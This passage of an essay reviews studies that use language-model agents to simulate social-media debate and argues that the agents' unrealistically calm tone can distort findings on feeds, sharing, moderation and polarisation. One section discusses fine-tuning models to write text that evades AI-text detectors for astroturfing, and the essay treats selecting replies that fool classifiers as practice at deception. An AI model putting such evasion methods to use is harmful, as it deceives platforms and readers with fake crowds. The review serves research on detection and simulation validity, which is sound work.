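The strongest push brought misunderstandings close to the human rate but made doubt and mistakes far too common. If emotion behaves the same way, a push that produces the right amount of irritation could produce too much contempt.

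Steering also made the simulated students less distinct. Jeong and colleagues gave the model profiles of individual students and had a second model rank four conversations by how clearly they expressed each profile. The second model most often ranked the unsteered conversation first and the most strongly steered one last. Applying the same anger vector to Maria and Tom might likewise make both of them angrier and less like themselves. A designer could set λ separately for each agent and each message, but would then need to know how angry each of them should be.

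### The cost of realistic hostility

Text that passes for a real person's anger is useful outside research. Dawkins and colleagues worry about astroturfing, in which someone creates a fake crowd to make a view look popular. Fact-checking does little against it because the posts may contain no false claims. None of the team's fine-tuning runs cost more than $26. They acknowledge that their results could help people trying to avoid detection, but argue that such people are probably fine-tuning models already and that researchers need to test detectors under realistic conditions.

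That argument is convincing for research on detection but weaker for simulations, where the researcher may not need undetectable text. Selecting the replies most likely to fool a classifier is a reasonable way to measure how good an imitation can get. But it is also practice at deception, and it improved emotional realism only indirectly, if at all.

The methods that worked best in the computational Turing test also depend on copying particular people. To make Maria more realistic, a researcher would take a real nurse's posts and have a model write new ones in her style. Pagan and colleagues used public posts and took care to protect users' privacy, and their institutions' rules didn't require an ethical review. But someone who once lost her temper about an election hasn't agreed to have a model write abuse in her style. The risk to her is greater if the results include examples that readers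 could trace to her.

Measuring the strength of hostility can upset the people who have to read the posts. Diallo and colleagues warned their participants that they might feel discomfort, even though they were reading about fairly ordinary subjects. A study of abortion arguments would need people to rate slurs and threats, some of them aimed at groups they belong to. Automatic classifiers would spare them this, but researchers can't rely on classifiers alone because they confuse anger and disgust.

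Models with weaker safeguards will write more hostile text, but its strength, frequency or targets may still be wrong, so the added hostility isn't always worth the risks. A researcher comparing how well different feed designs spread news links may not need any slurs, and could label a post "furious" without generating its text. But someone studying whether insults drive moderate people out of a discussion does need something close to real insults, and has a much better reason to accept the risks.

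## Which conclusions from simulations the gap undermines

A simulation with the wrong tone can still produce the right result if tone doesn't affect that result. In a test of a feed algorithm, tone often does affect it. People decide what to share partly by how a post is worded, their shares determine who sees it, and the people who see it may reply, follow its author or leave. If the initial posts are too calm, the error can carry through to the results.

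### From a missing word to a different feed

Researchers have measured the link between wording and sharing many times. *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (Brady, Wills and colleagues, 2017) analysed 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. It classed a word as "moral-emotional" if it was on both a list of moral words and a list of emotional words, as "hate" is. Each extra moral-emotional word was associated with an average of 20% more retweets (19% for gun control, 17% for same-sex marriage and 24% for climate change).

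These increases multiply, so a tweet with two such words should get 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 times as many retweets as the same tweet without them. If a language model writes the calm version, it gets 1/1.44, or about 69%, of the retweets the original would get.

That figure is probably too high. In *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021) looked for the effect in six other sets of tweets and found it in only two. In one of those two, it disappeared after they controlled for variables such as the author's follower count. They also tested the deliberately absurd theory that the letters X, Y and Z make tweets spread, and found a positive link in four of the six sets. These results show how easily a correlation can turn up in this kind of data, though they don't prove that moral-emotional words have no effect.

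The effect held up better in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (Brady, Rathje and colleagues, 2025). Its replication with 849,266 tweets found a 15% increase in shares per word, and its meta-analysis of 27 studies found 12%, with a confidence interval from 6% to 19%. At 12%, a post that loses two of these words loses about 20% of its shares. Across the confidence interval, that loss ranges from 11% to 29%.

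A lack of anger in a simulation doesn't always mean too little sharing, though. In the 2017 data, anger went with more sharing of tweets about climate change but less sharing of tweets about same-sex marriage, where the mood was mostly celebratory. Sadness went with less sharing on all three topics. The results also depend on how researchers measure the language. *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data* (Cheng, Rice and colleagues, 2025), an unfinished study of moral language in general, found that such language predicted slightly fewer retweets in a set of #MeToo tweets when the researchers used a word list, but nearly twice as many when a language model did the labelling.

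Even a 12% increase in shares per moral-emotional word can build up in a feed. Suppose 20 of 100 posts are heated, with two such words each, and the other 80 are calm, with none. A chronological feed gives the heated posts 20% of the space. Each heated post gets 1.12² ≈ 1.25 times as many shares as a calm one, so if a feed instead allocates space in proportion to the shares each kind of post got in the previous round, the heated posts take up 24% after one round, 28% after two and 33% after three.

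If the agents in the same test never write a heated post, such posts make up 0% of both feeds. The researcher then wrongly concludes that ranking by shares has no effect on tone, because there were no heated posts for the ranking to promote.

The researcher could get the same false result from agents that write heated posts but don't prefer to share them. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* describes a theory that people share such posts to reinforce their group identity and because the posts catch their attention, and that likes and algorithms amplify both tendencies. A language model processes every post in the feed, eye-catching or not, and has no standing in a group to protect. *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (2026) warns against assuming that agents respond through the same mechanisms as people. A feed test therefore needs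 agents that choose what to share as people do, as well as realistic posts.

Wording can also affect who connects with whom. In the 2017 study, moral-emotional words in tweets about gun control and climate change increased retweets more among people on the tweeter's political side than among opponents. The difference wasn't significant for same-sex marriage. People discover new accounts through retweets, so heated posts could help divide a network. But simulated networks divide sharply even when the agents are polite, so they may divide for a different reason.

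### Six changes to a simulated platform

This matters for Larooij and Törnberg's conclusions. Besides partisan segregation in their network, they found that 10% of posts got 90% of the reposts, and that more partisan users had slightly more followers (a correlation of 0.11) and reposts (0.09).

A chronological feed spread attention much more evenly. The Gini coefficient for followers, which is 0 if everyone has the same number and approaches 1 if one user has them all, fell from 0.83 to 0.51. But the link between partisanship and popularity grew stronger. A "bridging" feed, which promotes posts that software rates highly for empathy and reasoning, weakened that link and moved the E-I index from −0.84 to −0.74. But it also concentrated attention on a few high-scoring posts. Giving less prominence to popular posts reduced inequality somewhat. Showing more posts from the other party, hiding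 follower and repost counts, and hiding biographies had little effect.

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the problems may lie in "networks that grow through emotionally reactive sharing", but none of their outcomes measures emotion. The agents read posts before reposting them, so emotional wording could have influenced their choices. However, the researchers don't report how emotional the posts were or whether agents preferred the emotional ones. The agents may simply have shared posts from their own side. Hiding biographies barely changed the segregation, so agents could presumably recognise their own side from the posts alone, and a polite argument for a national abortion standard identifies its writer as a Democrat about as well as an angry argument does. The simulation therefore supports the claim that partisan sharing can produce a divided and unequal network, but not the claim that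 emotion drives the process.

The gap undermines the finding about attention least of these results. Popular posts become more visible and then more popular, and a chronological feed breaks that loop whatever the tone of the posts.

The bridging result is much less secure. Larooij and Törnberg implemented each change in an extreme form, so they treat the effects as upper limits on what a real platform could achieve. That reasoning fails if the simulated posts were already polite, because a feed that favours empathy would then have little hostility to demote and might have a larger effect among real people. In a 2025 experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, cited in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, reranking posts that expressed partisan animosity changed affective polarisation among real users.

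### Simulated readers of real tweets

The agents in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* read tweets by real people, so any anger in their feeds came from people. Only about 10% of each feed was political. The agents could comment, but their comments didn't appear in anyone else's feed. The study measured how often they liked, reposted or commented on news posts or followed news accounts, which the tone of their own writing could hardly affect.

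The comparison with people is also more informative than most. When the researchers added two news posts to a 40-post feed, news's share of engagement rose by 1.33 percentage points for each extra point of news in the feed. The increase was 1.11 points with four added posts, and 1.36 in the human study, which measured what people watched on YouTube.

The researchers had no such comparison for their largest effect, which came from moving news to the top of the feed. In the unmodified feed, 70% of engagement went to the first three posts, whether or not they were news. The researchers point out that language models are sensitive to the position of text in a long prompt, so part of the effect may not reflect how people scroll.

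Emotion could still affect this study through what the agents read. A person may skip a sober report on hospital funding and stop to read an outraged post further down. If outrage attracts agents less than it attracts people, the simulation will overestimate how much attention the sober report would get.

### A feed trained on polite opponents

In Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PolicySim*, toxicity is part of the mechanism itself. Their agents run on a small Qwen model that the researchers trained further on real tweets, and they discuss anti-abortion legislation after the *Roe* ruling. An algorithm learns which posts to show to which agents by collecting a reward for each reaction:

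reward = (stance gap / 2) × engagement × max(0, 1 − 4 × toxicity)

The stance gap is the distance between the author's and reader's stances, from 0 to 2. Engagement is a weight for the type of reaction, and toxicity is the reaction's toxicity score. The reward is highest when opponents interact politely. A reaction with a toxicity of 0.05 keeps 80% of the reward, one at 0.13 keeps 48%, and one at 0.25 or above gets none.

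The trained feed raised the share of interactions between opposing sides from 4% to 56%, while average toxicity fell from 0.056 to 0.039. A competing algorithm raised the share to 50%, but toxicity rose to 0.063.

These figures compare one feed with another, not agents with people. Törnberg and colleagues put the average for American tweets in English at about 0.13, and replies to an opponent about abortion are presumably worse than the average tweet. The penalty takes away 22% of the reward at the simulation's starting average of 0.056, and would take away 52% at 0.13. The algorithm has therefore learned to bring opponents together in a population where they seldom insult each other. On a real platform, the same pairings might bring it little reward and start many fights.

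Huang and colleagues' main checks on realism don't compare the amount of anger in real and simulated posts. On one measure of similarity in meaning to real posts, the agents' posts scored 88 out of 100, but a random baseline scored 74. Other checks cover which actions the agents chose and how naturally they seemed to interact.

The average stance also moved from 0.01 to 0.38 on a scale from −1 to 1, toward support for the legislation. That is a large shift for a feed meant only to mix viewpoints. Agents are often too easily persuaded in conversation, so the shift may be weak evidence of how the feed would affect people.

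### Real people among the agents

In Donkers and Ziegler's experiment on universal basic income, people noticed the emotional tone of the agents' polarised posts, but their opinions didn't change significantly more in the polarised version than in the moderate one. The largest average shift was 0.41 points on a five-point scale, away from basic income, among people who saw the polarised version in which 70% of the posts opposed it.

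The clearest change in behaviour was in commenting. People wrote an average of 0.28 comments in the polarised version and 0.77 in the moderate one. There was no significant difference in likes or reposts. So the heated version discouraged replies without encouraging sharing, which is not what the research on moral-emotional words would lead you to expect. The participants mostly held moderate views on basic income, however, and people who enjoy a political fight might have reacted differently. (The engagement figures also seem to cover about 137 people, although the paper gives the number of participants as 122.)

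Emotion may not have caused the difference. The agents in the polarised version also took more extreme positions and admitted less doubt. To isolate the effect of emotion, the researchers would have to change only the tone and keep the positions and arguments the same. The agents also wrote nothing new while a participant was on the platform, so no one who commented got an angry reply. The experiment had no group that saw no debate, so it can't show whether reading either version changed people's opinions.

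Still, the drop in comments is a human response that a simulation of the same platform should reproduce. A simulation can't reproduce it if every agent must reply in every round.

### Questions that depend on anger and questions that don't

Studies of harassment, outrage, moderation and emotional contagion are the most vulnerable, because hostility is their subject. For example, if 5 in 100 human comments have a toxicity score above 0.8, a rule that deletes every such comment removes 5% of a real discussion. In a simulation, the same rule would remove nothing and look pointless if the agents never write such comments, but it might remove 20% and look like heavy censorship if they exaggerate hostility.

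The effects researchers look for in this area can be small. *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (2026) tested removing the 10% of users who engaged most with toxic posts. In dense networks, this reduced the spread of hateful posts by 7.5% to 12.9% and that of harmless posts by 5.7%. In a sparse network, the hateful post spread further. A slight error in how the agents respond to hostility could easily change the balance between benefit and harm. The simulation also matched real cascades less well when the agents had no information about toxicity, and worse still when every agent had the same profile.

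Agents in moderation studies are not always too calm. In *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (2025), toxic comments tended to get toxic replies, with a correlation of 0.39. Most agents also became more toxic when the researchers grouped the five most toxic ones with the least toxic one. But agreeableness was more strongly correlated with toxicity in agents (−0.32) than in real users (−0.18). A moderator who targeted disagreeable users would therefore do better in the simulation than on a real site.

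Whether the gap undermines a study of how opinions change or networks divide depends on the explanation the researcher is testing. A calm simulation can test whether people sort themselves by party label, but not whether contempt drives them apart.

Anger matters much less for mapping the arguments in a debate. Maria's polite reply to Tom contains more policy reasons than her furious one. Agents could give a researcher a useful first list of arguments for and against state bans, though the list might leave out bad-faith arguments and the personal experiences behind people's anger.

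Agents could also help organisers rehearse a deliberative forum, where a facilitator keeps order and participants have agreed to listen. Organisers might use them to check whether the briefing material leaves obvious questions unanswered. But a facilitator who wants to practise calming someone down needs an agent that can simulate a participant losing their temper.

### Whether a model may leave anger out

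Larooij and Törnberg can reasonably answer some of this criticism. They wanted a minimal platform that reproduces well-known large-scale patterns, rather than a full recreation of a real one, so that they could look for the mechanisms behind those patterns. Every model leaves things out, and the older simulations of opinion leave out language altogether.

In those older simulations, however, the researcher chooses what to omit and can see the whole rule that remains. A language model's calm tone is a side effect of its training. The model also replaces anger with politeness instead of just omitting it, and other agents respond to the polite messages.

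Reproducing a known pattern in a simulation is also weak evidence about its cause. For example, party labels, angry reposts and recommendations could each produce a segregated network. A researcher whose simulation leaves out realistic anger therefore needs to show that including it wouldn't change the conclusion, especially if the conclusion mentions emotion.

The same two researchers, Larooij and Törnberg (2025), reviewed the field in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* and found that simulations still aren't validated enough. They argued that language models may make validation harder, because nobody can easily inspect how the models reach their outputs. A more recent paper has a blunter title, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026).

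### What a credible study would report

A credible study needs a human baseline from the same kind of exchange. It should compare agents' replies to opponents with people's replies to opponents, on the same topic and with the same labelling method. If the outcome depends on sharing, the researcher should also check whether agents favour heated posts as much as people do.

Comparing the average toxicity or anger of simulated and human messages isn't enough, because the amount of variation can differ too. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites a review in which most of the studies that measured variation in behaviour found less of it among agents than among people. A researcher could report the share of simulated messages with toxicity scores above 0.5 and above 0.8, next to the human shares, and do the same for readers' ratings of anger. This requires many messages, since a sample of 200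 will contain only about two from the angriest 1%.

Testing several models is better than testing one, but agreement between them can mislead. Larooij and Törnberg repeated their basic simulation with a Llama model and a DeepSeek model and got the same general patterns, so the patterns are less likely to come from a quirk of GPT-4o-mini. They could still come from habits that all three models learned in post-training. Adding a base model, or a model trained further on real posts, would be a stronger check.

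The most direct test is to change the debate's intensity and see whether the conclusion changes. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) uses a design that researchers could adapt. Each simulation starts from a real r/politics post and runs twice with the same random seed, once with a toxic agent and once with a neutral version of that agent. Any difference between the runs starts with that agent's prompt, but small differences in wording can still make two conversations diverge, so researchers need many pairs.

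For a feed test, the researcher could write three versions of each post with the same stance and arguments: one as calm as the agents' usual posts, one as angry as the human baseline, and one angrier than that. The researcher would then test every feed design with each version. If the bridging feed beats the chronological one at all three levels of anger, calm agents were good enough for that comparison. If it wins only when the posts are as angry as real ones, a researcher who relied on the calm agents would have rejected a design that works.
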